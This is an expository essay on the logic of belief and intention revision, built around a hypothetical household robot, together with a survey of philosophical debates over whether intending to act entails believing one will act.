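
◇₀ do(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀ do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀( do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁ )

This is a strong belief, which in these logics means a belief about what is possible or inevitable regardless of what the agent intends. "Strong" doesn't refer to confidence. Strong beliefs describe the whole tree, so they stay the same whichever path Bobby chooses.

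Now suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook it at time 1. Its weak beliefs are whatever follows from its strong beliefs together with the assumption that it carries out its intentions:

WB(SB, I) = Cn( SB ∪ { do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I } )

Here SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, and Cn( ) is everything that follows from the statements in the brackets. Bobby weakly believes there will be cooked food at time 2. It also weakly believes it won't buy cleaning equipment at time 1, since it will be cooking then and will have spent the money.

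Dudley's problem is solved if the consistency checker uses only strong beliefs. Dudley strongly believes that the train crushes Nell on every path where nobody moves her. Adopting a plan doesn't remove any branches from the tree, so he keeps that belief. His belief that Nell will be safe is a weak belief, which he can use to plan the walk home but the checker can't use as evidence that she needs no rescue.

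### What an intention takes for granted

The logic treats the preconditions of an action differently from its results. If Bobby intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will have food. It does not have to believe that it has enough money, but it must not believe that it doesn't. Van Zee and colleagues compare this to an intention to take the train to Paris tomorrow. Inferring from the intention that there are tickets left would be wishful thinking, but nobody can sensibly intend to take the train while believing that the tickets have sold out. The traveller therefore assumes that tickets are available and can check this later.

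This is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, which eventually requires the agent to settle on the means. Bobby can intend to cook at time 1 without having decided how to get the ingredients. Shoham thought this optimism suited how planners work, since it lets them add an action whenever their current beliefs don't rule it out and then build further plans on it.

Checking the assumptions one at a time is not enough. Van Zee and Doder give the example of a researcher who wants to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but can afford only one. If she stays at home at time 0, she could still pay for the workshop at that moment, so its precondition holds. At time 1 she still has the money, so the precondition for the conference holds too. Both preconditions hold on this path only because she skips the workshop.

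They therefore introduce preconditions for whole sequences of actions. The statement pre(food, equip)₀ means that at time 0 the conditions are in place for buying food and then buying equipment. If there are free steps between the intended actions, the test allows any action in them. For an intention to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, it is:

Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(food, x, equip)₀

The large ∨ means "or", and x ranges over all the actions Bobby could perform at time 1. Bobby's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs do not imply that Cohere(I) is false. This means that, as far as Bobby can tell, there is some way to do everything it intends. Van Zee and colleagues count an agent as committed to its intentions as long as this condition holds.

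A coherent agent's weak beliefs provably never contradict one another. But an agent whose weak beliefs are consistent may still be incoherent, because the logic makes preconditions sufficient for an action but not necessary. For example, a tree may contain a path on which Bobby buys food even though Bobby strongly believes that the precondition for buying food is false. Adding the intention to buy food to that belief produces no contradiction, so the coherence condition is needed to rule out the combination.

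### When Bobby learns something new

Research on belief change usually starts from AGM, a theory named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It sets out postulates that any rational method of revising beliefs should satisfy. For example, the agent must accept new information, and if that information is consistent with its existing beliefs, it should give up none of them.

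Van Zee and colleagues apply these postulates to strong beliefs and add five of their own for intentions. The revised intentions must be coherent with the beliefs. The agent must adopt a new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even if this means discarding all the others. If it can add the new intention to the existing ones without losing coherence, it must keep them all. It may not adopt any other new intentions, and it may not drop more of the old ones than it has to.

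An agent revises its beliefs first, then adjusts its intentions to fit them. Its intentions don't affect which strong beliefs it gives up, so Bobby can't reject the news that it is short of money just because it was planning to go shopping.

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and believes it can afford both. It ranks the possibilities by how surprising they would be. Being able to afford both has rank 0, which means Bobby believes it. Being able to afford either one but not both has rank 1, only the cheaper one has rank 2, and neither has rank 3. Bobby then learns that it can't afford both. It takes the least surprising possibility that fits this news, so it now believes it can afford either one but not both. The possibilities that fit the news each move down one rank, and the one that doesn't fit moves up to rank 1. Bobby keeps the new ranking in case it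 learns something else.

The old intentions are no longer coherent, so Bobby must drop one. The five postulates allow him to keep either. To choose, van Zee and colleagues add a rule that goes through the intentions in order of time and keeps each one that is coherent with those already kept. Bobby therefore keeps the intention to buy food and drops the one to buy equipment. The rule is simple to apply, but it does not account for which purchase matters more.

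### When Bobby gets a new order

Now suppose Bobby knows from the start that it can't afford both food and cleaning equipment, and intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. Someone tells it to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. Bobby can afford the equipment if it buys nothing else, so it has to adopt the new intention. It can perform only one action at a time, so it drops the intention to cook. It can't pay for both food and equipment, so it also drops the intention to buy food. Bobby's weak beliefs change, because it now expects to buy equipment instead of buying food and cooking. Its strong beliefs stay the same, because it has learned nothing about its money or the shops.

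The original Bobby annoyed its owners by abandoning each task for the next one, and the postulates would still allow this whenever two tasks clashed. Van Zee and colleagues follow the usual practice in AGM, in which something outside the database decides whether to accept an input before it is added. The planner would then have to provide the stability that Bratman wanted from intentions, so Bobby's owners couldn't tell from the intention database alone how long an intention would last.

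Which intentions an agent keeps can also depend on whether it takes in changes together or one at a time. In another of their examples, someone intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. She learns that she won't be able to eat after the dentist, and also decides to see a film at the time she had set aside for the meal. If she takes in both changes at once, she keeps the dentist appointment and replaces the meal with the film. If she first takes in only the news about eating, she might cancel the dentist to keep the meal. The film then replaces the meal anyway, so she has cancelled the dentist unnecessarily. The earliest-first rule would have prevented this, because it keeps the dentist appointment in either case.

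Van Zee and colleagues also prove that any revision method that satisfies all the postulates behaves as if it used a ranking of possible trees by plausibility and a function that selects which intentions to keep. Anyone who knew both could predict how the agent would respond to any new fact or order that the logic can express. The theorem covers plans only up to a fixed time, because beliefs about an endless future might not fit into a single formula.

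### Robbing a bank

Coherence requires only that there be some way to carry out all the intentions, even one that nobody wants. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and gets an order to buy equipment at time 2. It doesn't have the money for both, but it could rob a bank at time 1. The two intentions are therefore coherent, and if robbing the bank is the only way to make both purchases, Bobby weakly believes that it will do so.

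Bobby's other intentions imply that it will rob a bank, but Bobby does not intend the robbery, because the pair (rob, 1) is not in its intention database. If the planner never adds the robbery as an intention, Bobby may well reach the shop at time 2 without any money. A means-end coherent agent would eventually have to intend the robbery or give up one of the purchases, but the database does not enforce this.

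Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank, whatever happens. They say that Bobby would then turn down the order to buy equipment. But their own postulates seem to imply that Bobby has to accept the order and give up buying food, because it can afford the equipment if it doesn't buy the food. Bobby doesn't rob a bank in either case, but if it gives up buying food, the household might not get the dinner it was counting on.

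A strong belief can also change. If Bobby later learned that it could rob a bank after all, robbery would again be available as a way to make both purchases possible. For an action the robot must never perform, they recommend leaving it off the list of available actions. Using a strong belief to prohibit robbery is also strange, since it represents something Bobby should not do as something it cannot do.

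### Believing that an action is inevitable

An agent can believe that it will perform an action without having decided to. Imagine two robots that both expect to be at the charger at time 3. The manufacturer of the wired robot has built in a routine that takes it there at that time, and the robot strongly believes that this is inevitable. It has no intentions. The free robot believes that it could charge at time 3 or do something else, and it intends to charge:

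Wired robot: □₀ do(charge)₃ is in SB, and I is empty

Free robot: ◇₀ do(charge)₃ and ◇₀ ¬do(charge)₃ are in SB, and I = {(charge, 3)}

By the definition of weak belief, do(charge)₃ follows in both cases, so both robots can truthfully tell their owner that they will be at the charger at time 3.

The postulates make the two robots respond differently to new information. Suppose both learn that it is possible to skip the charging. This contradicts the wired robot's strong belief, so the robot has to give that belief up, and since it has no intention to charge, it no longer expects to. The free robot already believed it could skip the charging, so its beliefs and intentions stay the same, and it still expects to charge.

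If the owner instead asks them to wash the car at time 3, the wired robot can't adopt the intention, because on every path it believes possible it will be charging then. It still expects to charge. The free robot, assuming it can wash the car, adopts the new intention and drops the old one, so it no longer expects to be at the charger.

Evidence about what is possible changes what both the wired robot and the free robot expect, but the free robot's expectation also changes with what it decides to do. Bobby's expectation of the bank robbery differs from both, since Bobby would stop expecting the robbery as soon as it dropped either purchase.

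An outsider who hears only the prediction can't tell these cases apart. Suppose Ann tells Ben she will be at the café at noon. She may have decided to have lunch with him, or she may believe she can't get out of a shift her employer has given her there. If she has a shift, a better offer from her former colleague won't keep her away, but she may not come if her employer cancels the shift. If she has decided to have lunch with Ben, the colleague's offer might keep her away, and her employer's plans make no difference. Ben could learn which case it is by asking what would change her mind, and a designer could check the two databases.

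### Earlier logics and a more practical model

Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge had already distinguished strong from weak beliefs in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007). Their system represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately and has a component for practical reasoning, which Shoham's view treats as a black box. According to van Zee and colleagues, the system describes revision mainly as operations on formulas and does not link these to a ranking of possible worlds. It therefore has no counterpart to van Zee and colleagues' theorem about predicting how an agent will revise.

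Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave the first formal version of the database view in *Joint Revision of Belief and Intention* (2010). Their coherence condition checks each intended action's preconditions separately, so the researcher who can afford only one trip passes it. Van Zee and Doder raise two further objections. One is that the earlier logic allows beliefs about what will actually happen among the beliefs that are supposed to be independent of intentions. Suppose an agent intends to paint the fence at time 2, but believes that it will rain at time 1 and that there is no path on which it rains at time 1 and the agent paints the fence at time 2. The agent could pass the coherence test, because the precondition for painting might still hold on some path. But its weak beliefs are contradictory, since painting the fence at time 2 implies that it does not rain at time 1.

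The later logic avoids this by allowing only strong beliefs in the belief database, so the database can include rain at time 1 only if that rain is inevitable. The other objection is that Icard and colleagues give a circular definition of the set of paths that fits the agent's beliefs, so their main theorem fails for beliefs about what is possible or necessary. Icard and Pacuit later co-authored the 2020 paper, which acknowledges problems with the earlier version.

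The database theories are also hard to turn into working agents. Leask, in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, complains that such theories are typically neither tractable nor suited to agent programming. For example, checking the coherence condition requires considering every possible way of filling the free steps between intended actions. With ten available actions and six free steps, there are already a million sequences.

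GROVE starts from the agent's goals and its plans for achieving them. It works out the ways the agent could interleave the steps of these plans, discards those the agent couldn't execute, and picks the one the agent most prefers. Considering every interleaving may not be feasible, so a bounded version uses only a sample, and Leask states conditions under which this version still commits to a rational choice.

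Leask uses the example of a Mars rover that intends to collect several rocks and put them in a bin. On the way it notices another rock, works out that it can fit this one in as well, and decides to collect it. It gives up when it discovers that the rock is the tip of a buried boulder. Later, as the rover backs up to the bin, its wheels slip. One rock falls into the bin by accident, so the rover should drop its intention to put that rock there. Another falls on the ground, and the rover should pick it up and try again. Bobby's database would handle the boulder well enough, since the new belief makes the intention incoherent. It has no way of responding to the rock on the ground, because its postulates only allow it to keep old intentions, drop them or accept a new one from the planner. GROVE can find another way to achieve a goal because it records the goal.

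It also allows the rover to abandon an intention it has made progress on if it prefers an incompatible alternative. One would therefore have to know the rover's preferences as well as its beliefs to predict whether it will keep an intention.

### What the database leaves out

Van Zee and colleagues deliberately leave goals out of their logic, so it contains no record of why Bobby intends anything. If the guests cancel a dinner party, Bobby keeps its intention to buy the food, much as Nora did with her pointless filling, until the planner enters something that conflicts with it. A designer could make the guests' attendance a precondition of buying food, but then Bobby would treat a pointless purchase as an impossible one. Adding goals would let Bobby replace an intention it can't carry out. It would also move part of the planning into the database, which would then have to work out which facts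 stay true and which ones later actions change.

The logic also assumes that every action has a single, certain result. When Bobby intends to cook, it weakly believes that there will be cooked food, without allowing for the chance that the food burns. The logic has no degrees of belief or coherence, so a plan with a one in a thousand chance of working passes the coherence test just as a safe plan does.

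As a remedy, van Zee and colleagues sketch a version with probabilities, in which an agent's intentions are coherent only if the probability that it can carry them all out is above some threshold. The threshold for belief would normally be higher, so Bobby could intend to catch a bus that it thought would probably run, without believing outright that the bus would run. Bobby's weak beliefs would depend on how probable each statement was given that it performed all its intended actions. It would therefore still be certain of performing them all, however often it had failed to in the past.

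## Must an agent that intends to act believe that it will?

In van Zee and colleagues' logic, Bobby is certain that it will do whatever it intends. People are usually less certain. A man may intend to post his bills on the way to work but doubt that he will, because he knows he is forgetful. Philosophers disagree about whether he can intend to post them if he does not believe he will. Cognitivists about intention think he can't, because they hold that an intention is, or essentially involves, a belief that one will act. Some of them, including Marušić and Schwenkler in *Intending is Believing*, identify the intention with a belief. Others claim only that nobody has the intention without the belief, which is enough to imply that the forgetful man does not intend to post his bills.

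### "I may not be there"

*Why Cognitivism?* (Levy, 2018) quotes a conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice imagined in 1971. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend replies that he will enjoy it. The man then says he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His friend complains that he should have said so at first, for example by saying he intended to go if he was not in prison. Cognitivists can easily explain the friend's confusion. On their view, by saying he intended to go, the man implied that he believed he would, and then he took it back.

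People use the same words to express intentions and predictions. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, someone says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed. If asked why he didn't get up, he can't reply that he wasn't talking about the future. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, thinks the easiest way to explain how one sentence can express both an intention and a belief is to say that the intention is a belief.

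Levy is not convinced. An unprepared student may say "I'm going to pass the exam" to reassure himself, and nobody concludes that he believes it. Even when the speaker is making an assertion, the belief may be only a conversational implicature, something the remark suggests without strictly implying, and a speaker can cancel an implicature. Levy points out that there seems to be nothing wrong with saying that one intends to climb a mountain but suspects one might not make it. Grice's concertgoer can be understood in the same way. Once he mentions the police, his friend has no trouble understanding him and objects only that he should have mentioned them sooner.

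Levy adds a test based on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which are as absurd to think as to say. If intending entailed believing, deciding to do something without believing that one will do it should be equally absurd. But the forgetful man seems to do this, and he does not seem absurd. Levy concludes that the way people talk about their plans gives cognitivism little support, but does not claim that this refutes it.

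### Relying on an intention

A cognitivist can also argue from how people plan around their intentions. Schwenkler observes that if he intends to speak at a conference in February, he will book a hotel and keep those days free. He asks why he would book a room in that city unless he believed he was going to be there. David Velleman similarly asks why anyone else should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he is agnostic about whether he will be there.

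Levy answers that other people rely on what Velleman tells them. If he says he will be in Chicago and doesn't mention his doubts, they will assume he expects to be there, and he will have misled them. For his own planning, it may be enough to believe there is a reasonable chance he will go. He could, for example, book a room that he can cancel.

Cognitivism would also explain why intentions have to be consistent with beliefs. Suppose someone intends to fly on Sunday and believes that the airport will be closed all day. If her intention involves the belief that she will fly, she has contradictory beliefs. Some cognitivists explain means-end coherence in a similar way. Someone who believes that she will read a certain book today, and that she can do so only by going to the library, should also believe that she will go there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman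 objects that she could satisfy this requirement on her beliefs just by predicting that she will go, whereas means-end coherence requires her to intend to go.

Bratman's own account of consistency, based on what plans are for, also rules out a traveller intending to fly from an airport that she thinks is closed, but it does not require her to believe that she will fly.

### Ten carbon copies

In a well-known example from Donald Davidson, a man writes on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, pressing hard to make ten copies. He doesn't know whether the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he seems to be making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't believe that he is.

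Davidson's example is a counterexample to cognitivism only if the man intends to make ten copies. He does according to the Simple View, Bratman's name for the claim that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. *Contrastive Intentions* notes that many people find this claim obvious at first. But a cognitivist can reject it and say that the man makes the copies intentionally while intending only to try. The example therefore shows that cognitivism and the Simple View cannot both be true, but not which is false.

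Other cognitivists reply that the man does know what he is doing. Someone can be crossing a road even if he never reaches the other side, and in the same sense the man is making ten copies even if he has to go over some of them again. This reply works less well for the man who intends to post the bills, because he has not started yet.

### One target, then two

Bratman's argument against the Simple View does not assume cognitivism. It uses the video game with two targets, of which the player knows he can hit only one. Bratman builds up to this case in stages. At first the player has one game with one target, which he doubts he will hit. He is skilful, though, and hits it intentionally. Bratman sees no problem in saying that he also intended to hit it, despite his doubts. Then the player adds a second game. He could intend to hit each target, because as far as he knows he might hit both.

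It becomes irrational for the player to intend to hit each target only when he learns that he can't hit both. Learning this need not make him less confident that he will hit either one. If he intends only to try for each, as Bratman concludes, then he can hit target 1 intentionally without having intended to hit it, and the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View could reply that the only thing the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets, which he can consistently intend. Bratman accepts this description of someone who fires a single gun at two targets standing close together, hoping to hit either. But the game player guides one missile by watching target 1 and the other by watching target 2, and he stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit it.

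Some philosophers think that the player rationally intends both hits. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, lists their reasons, one of which is that nobody can try to do something without intending to do it. He offers them a weaker consistency requirement, which says that an agent that intends one end must not intend another if it believes that intending the second would prevent the first. The player satisfies this requirement because he is not confident enough in his aim to believe that intending to hit target 1 would make him hit it, which would end the game before he could hit target 2. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure he would hit it if he intended to, intending both hits would violate the requirement. Núñez does not argue that the weaker requirement is the right one. But if the player does rationally intend both hits, cognitivism is false, because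 it would require him to believe that he will hit each target while knowing that he can't hit both.

As a compromise, Richard Holton suggests that people can have partial intentions as well as partial beliefs. A partial intention belongs to a tentative plan that the agent backs up with an alternative. The player could then partially intend to hit target 1 and partially intend to hit target 2, without the inconsistency of fully intending both. However, Bratman can describe the case without a new kind of intention, by saying that the player fully intends to try for each target.

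Partial intentions don't explain the case of the bills either, because the man has no alternative plan for them and is completely settled on posting them. He only doubts that he will remember. A separate claim of Holton's does fit him. According to the review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton argues that an intention entails at most a partial belief that one will act.

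### Can the forgetful man intend to post his bills?

Cognitivists often say that people with such doubts intend only to try. This is plausible for the player and perhaps for the man making copies, but not for someone who is worried about forgetting. In another of Bratman's examples, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that, once on his bike, he may go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past. Holton points out that Bratman will have no trouble stopping if he remembers. If he forgets, he won't even try. He therefore has as much reason to doubt that he will try as to doubt that he will stop, so saying that he intends only to try doesn't help the cognitivist.

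Schwenkler suggests that many intentions have unstated conditions. His intention to speak at the conference is an intention to speak there if the airlines are operating and he doesn't have to look after a sick child. He can believe he will speak if those conditions hold, even if he isn't sure he will go. On this approach, the forgetful man might intend to post the bills if he remembers. But if the man finds the bills in his coat that evening, he will surely think he has failed to do something he intended, whereas Schwenkler has not failed in this way if he misses the conference because the airlines have shut down.

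A third reply is that confidence comes in degrees. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. Suppose the man's credence that he would post the bills this morning was 0.02 before he decided to, and is now 0.4. He still doesn't believe that he will post them, but his decision has made him much more confident. Levy reports Setiya's full condition as requiring that someone who intends to act either believes that he will, is more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or believes that he is taking some means towards it. The last alternative covers someone whose confidence has not risen.

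Bratman objects to requiring a minimum level of confidence instead, such as thinking it more likely than not that one will act, because intentions that meet the minimum could not always be combined into a larger plan. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that she will finish a report today and 0.6 that she will go swimming, and the two are independent. She meets the minimum for each, but her credence that she will do both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She could then rationally intend each without being able to rationally intend both, although the purpose of intentions is to fit together into plans. Raising the minimum to 0.9 does not solve the problem, because two independent actions with a credence of 0.92 each have a joint credence of about 0.85.

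In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark argues that intending entails believing but denies that the belief is part of the intention. He compares this to a planet, which must orbit a star that is not part of it. One of his arguments is that if you are about to open a door and don't know there is a cat behind it, you may be going to let the cat out, but you don't intend to. This shows that you can't intend something you have no idea you will do. It is less clear that you must believe you will do it, since the forgetful man has thought about posting his bills.

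Clark also defines "belief" broadly, so that you believe something if you represent it as true in a way that puts you in error if it is false. Some such beliefs come from deciding what to do rather than from looking for evidence. The forgetful man could have one, since he settled whether he will post the bills by deciding to, and if he forgets, he was wrong about what he would do. This may save the claim that he believes he will post them. But he could then have the belief while putting his chances of posting them at 0.4, so an observer could not rule it out by showing that his credence was low.

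### Not believing that one will, and believing that one won't

Let p be the statement that the man posts his bills today. Someone who doubts that he will post them does not believe p, written ¬BEL(p), while someone who has ruled it out believes that p is false, written BEL(¬p). Bratman says he believes neither that he will stop at the bookshop nor that he won't.

To plan, an agent usually needs only to lack the belief that it won't act, BEL(¬p). As long as the man thinks he might post the bills, it makes sense for him to buy stamps, walk past the postbox, and turn down a lift that would take him another way. He can plan on the assumption that he will post them, much as Bobby assumes that the preconditions of its actions will hold. If he believed he would not post them, buying stamps would be pointless. His doubts can even improve his planning, since he sets a reminder only because he knows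 he may forget.

Coordination often requires more confidence, but that confidence need not come from the intention. Suppose the man's wife will pay the bills herself unless she thinks he will post them. How confident she has to be depends on what a late payment would cost, and she can judge how likely he is to post them by considering both his intention and his memory. If he tells her that he intends to post them but may forget, she can remind him or pay them herself, and his intention is the same in either case.

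Someone may intend to act even while firmly believing that they will not. Bratman says only that it is normally irrational to combine this intention with this belief. Anscombe describes a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to.

Suppose Ben asks Ann how likely she is to come to lunch, and she says 40 per cent. She may have decided to come but know that the trains are unreliable, or she may still be considering a former colleague's invitation to have lunch elsewhere. She intends to come in the first case but not in the second, although her credence is 0.4 in both. Ben can't conclude from her low confidence alone that she doesn't intend to come. He would learn more by asking why she is unsure and whether she has turned the colleague down. But if he only wants to decide whether to order for two, he can use the 40 per cent without knowing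 the reason for it.

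## Does a firm belief that one will act amount to an intention?

Ann may intend to come to lunch even though she puts her chances at 40 per cent. If she put them at 95 per cent, Ben still couldn't be sure that she intended to come, because people often firmly believe that they will do things they don't intend to do. A man carrying boxes down to a dark cellar has tripped on the loose bottom step every time today, and he is sure that he will trip on it again, though he doesn't intend to. Mark has given up smoking every January for five years and has started again by Easter each time. He gave up again this January and is sure that he will be smoking by Easter, but he doesn't intend to be.

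The simplest form of cognitivism would make no distinction here:

INTEND(a) = BEL(I will do a)

On this definition, the first man intends to trip and Mark intends to relapse. The definition counts too many beliefs as intentions, a problem called promiscuity that Bratman has pressed against cognitivists. A cognitivist could exclude the trip by counting only beliefs about intentional actions, since the man won't trip on purpose. But this wouldn't exclude Mark's relapse, because he knows he will light his cigarette on purpose. People can even do something intentionally that they merely foresee. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man whose job is to pump water into a house carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he doesn't intend to.

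Cognitivists therefore add a condition to the belief. If the condition is just that the agent is committed to acting, they have not explained commitment in terms of belief.

### Beliefs that bring about the action

David Velleman adds a desire to the belief. On his definition, which Holton discusses in the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention* (2009), a belief that one will act is an intention only if it helps to make itself true and the agent has it because she wants it to come true. She must also believe both of these things about it. According to *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff, 2023), Velleman thinks such a belief can lead to action because agents are by nature moved to do what they rationally expect to do.

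Holton uses the case of an insomniac to explain why a belief that one will act also needs a desire to count as an intention. The man believes that he won't fall asleep and realises that this belief is keeping him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he held this belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to say that he intended to.

The desire condition also excludes Mark as long as his expectation comes only from his record. But suppose that part of him wants a cigarette, and that he expects to relapse partly because he would like an excuse. The expectation makes him careless about avoiding smokers, which helps cause the relapse, and he knows all this. He now seems to meet Velleman's conditions, although he has not decided to smoke and may still be throwing away his lighters.

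Velleman's conditions also don't guarantee commitment. They require the belief to lead to action, but not to last for any particular length of time. Someone could satisfy them and drop the belief as soon as she wanted something else slightly more.

Gilbert Harman and Kieran Setiya also build the belief's effect into what the agent believes:

INTEND(a) → BEL(I will do a because of this very belief)

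Setiya's reason, in a passage that Ratoff quotes, is that deciding would make no sense to someone who didn't think the decision would have an effect. Mark doesn't meet this condition, because he expects his craving to make him smoke whatever he believes about it. Bratman's pessimistic actor meets it but doesn't intend to stumble over his lines. He believes that he will stumble and that this belief will be the cause, since he worries about what he is going to do when he should be concentrating on his part.

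Harman and Setiya can exclude the actor because they also require the belief to come from practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, and to guide the action. The actor's belief disrupts his performance but doesn't guide him towards stumbling. If he found himself speaking fluently, he wouldn't try to stumble. However, guiding action is one of the roles Bratman gave to intention, so the second condition defines the belief partly by what an intention does.

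### Beliefs with a point

Marušić and Schwenkler hold that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, only the source of the belief separates an intention from a prediction. In their example, a student believes that she is going to fail an exam. Her belief is a prediction if she holds it because she hasn't studied, but an intention if she holds it because failing would impress someone she likes. The same fact can support either kind of belief, since the exam's difficulty may make her expect to fail or lead her to fail on purpose to prove a point.

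If someone says she is going to fail, asking her why can show whether she is predicting failure or intends it. She will explain what makes failure likely if it is a prediction, and the point of failing if it is an intention. Mark's belief that he will be smoking by Easter is a prediction, because he can support it by describing the last five years but can't say what the point of smoking would be.

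Side effects are harder to exclude. Petra intends to fly to Paris and believes that the flight will add to global warming. She considered the pollution when she decided to go, so her belief that she will pollute might seem to come from practical reasoning too. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that practical reasoning arranges actions as means to ends. Buying a ticket is part of Petra's plan as a means of getting to Paris. The pollution is only a result of the plan, and she isn't looking for a way to warm the planet.

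They also discuss a case that Sarah Paul takes from *Anna Karenina*. Anna concludes that she must end her affair and decides to do so, but her passion is too strong for her even to try. She seems to believe that she will end the affair but not to intend to end it. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that she doesn't believe it either, because she probably wouldn't say it if her lover asked and she doesn't plan as though the affair were over. This is a reasonable description of Anna, but Bratman would cite the same behaviour to show that she has no intention.

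Marušić and Schwenkler's account does leave room for commitment, through what they mean by the strength of a belief. Annie intends to go to a party but is open to staying at home and watching television. They say that she only weakly intends to go, and that this is the same as weakly believing that she will. To be fully resolute, she would have to be committed to going even if it became difficult or she were tempted to stay at home. The strength of such a belief therefore depends partly on how committed she is, that is, on how readily she would change her mind, so it is not a credence.

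They consider whether they disagree with Bratman only about the word "belief", and argue that his view is more cognitivist than he admits. He requires intentions and beliefs to fit together into one consistent picture of the future. It isn't irrational to imagine rain on a day one believes to be sunny, because imagination doesn't have to be true. If an intention can conflict with a belief, they argue, it has to be true too. But the conflict could have another source. An order to dig a cellar doesn't describe the ground, yet it conflicts with a survey that found solid rock, because the builder can't carry out the order.

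### Deciding as a kind of prediction

Ratoff defends a more radical cognitivism, which has no separate kind of practical reasoning. On this view, someone deciding what to do is predicting what she will do, using only evidence from a lifetime of seeing which ends she and other people pursue. Once she predicts that she will bring about a certain end, she plans by inferring its most likely causes. If she predicts that she will eat a burrito for lunch, she infers that she will walk to the food truck and buy one, because that best explains her eating it. The best explanation of her walking there and buying it is that her muscles will contract in a certain order. She then unconsciously predicts these contractions, and the prediction causes them.

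The attraction of the theory is economy, since it needs only one kind of reasoning and one set of norms. But if every belief about the future rests on evidence, an intention can't differ from a forecast in where it comes from. Ratoff therefore distinguishes them by what the agent believes:

INTEND(a) = BEL( I will intentionally do a, as a result of this very belief exerting rational pressure on me to intentionally do a )

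Rational pressure comes from beliefs that an agent can't consistently hold unless she acts. Suppose a guest believes that she will tell a risqué joke, and that she will tell it only if she starts planning now how to tell it. She must either start planning or give up one of these beliefs. She also believes that the joke will offend her prudish host, but she can keep this belief without planning the offence, because it will follow from the joke, so she intends to tell the joke and only foresees the offence. Similarly, the actor doesn't think he needs to plan his stumble, and Mark doesn't expect his forecast to make him plan his relapse.

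In Ratoff's hardest case, a seer whom you trust completely tells you that you will intentionally kill your father because the belief you are about to form will put you under rational pressure to do it. If you believe the seer, you have a belief with exactly the content of an intention. But surely a prophecy can't give you an intention to kill. Ratoff replies that you couldn't rationally believe the seer. All your experience is evidence that you act only to pursue an end or to take a means to one. You have never pursued anything like your father's death as an end, and you haven't concluded that it is a means to one.

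This reply works less well for a pleasant prophecy. If the seer says that you will spend the evening with a friend, which you often do for its own sake, your experience makes the prophecy easy to believe. You would then seem to acquire the intention just by hearing the prophecy, before considering whether to go.

Ratoff's definition also raises a problem about commitment. Ratoff's guest starts planning because she has more reason to believe that she will tell the joke than that she won't start planning. A shy guest may have better evidence that she won't start. She should then stop believing that she will tell the joke, and by that definition she would no longer intend to tell it. Such an intention drives planning only while the evidence favours the belief, so it gives little help to agents who have failed to follow through before.

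### Is this wishful thinking?

Grice thought that if intentions are beliefs about what one will do, as cognitivists hold, then intending is "licensed wishful thinking". Someone who decides to go to a concert comes to believe that she will be there because she wants to go, without having found any new evidence. She resembles a student who believes he will pass an exam because he would like to.

A follower of Velleman can reply that the student's belief does little to make him pass, whereas the concertgoer's belief helps to get her to the concert. Some predictions do help to bring about what they predict, but Holton reports two doubts about this reply, both from Rae Langton. The first is whether people can form such self-fulfilling beliefs at all. Imagine a box containing a card that has whichever colour you believe it to have. Any belief about its colour would be true, but it is hard to see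 how you could come to believe that it was red. The second doubt is whether it would be right to form such a belief even if you could, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world rather than make the world fit them.

Marušić and Schwenkler don't rely on self-fulfilling beliefs. They deny that it can be reasonable to believe something because believing it would be worthwhile. The concertgoer asks whether going is worthwhile, and since going is up to her, her answer settles what she will do. They borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something to reflect the truth and accepting it to create the truth. This also explains why the card case is odd, since you can't give the card a colour by doing anything and can only decide what to believe.

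The reply is convincing for the concert, because little stands in her way. It is less convincing for Mark, who decided in January never to smoke again. On Marušić and Schwenkler's view, he may keep believing that he will succeed despite evidence that it will be difficult, unless that evidence shows that success is impossible. But his wife would be unwise to share his belief after his five relapses.

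Ratoff avoids Grice's charge because he holds that beliefs about future actions may rest only on evidence. But the same restriction gives him trouble with the case of the shy guest.

### Does a belief about the means satisfy means-end coherence?

Some cognitivists hope to derive means-end coherence, the demand that agents intend the means to their ends, from the norms for beliefs. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, sets out how they might do so for a traveller who intends to go to New York this afternoon. If intending involves believing that one will act, she believes:

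(1) I will travel to New York this afternoon.

She also believes:

(2) I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.

Rationality requires her either to give up one of these beliefs or to accept what follows from them:

(3) I intend to buy a ticket.

The derivation ends with a belief that she intends to buy a ticket, but means-end coherence requires the intention itself. Suppose she fell asleep last night while comparing fares, before choosing one, and this morning she wrongly remembers choosing the noon flight. Her three beliefs are consistent, yet she doesn't intend to buy a ticket. This is another form of Bratman's objection about predicting that one will take the means.

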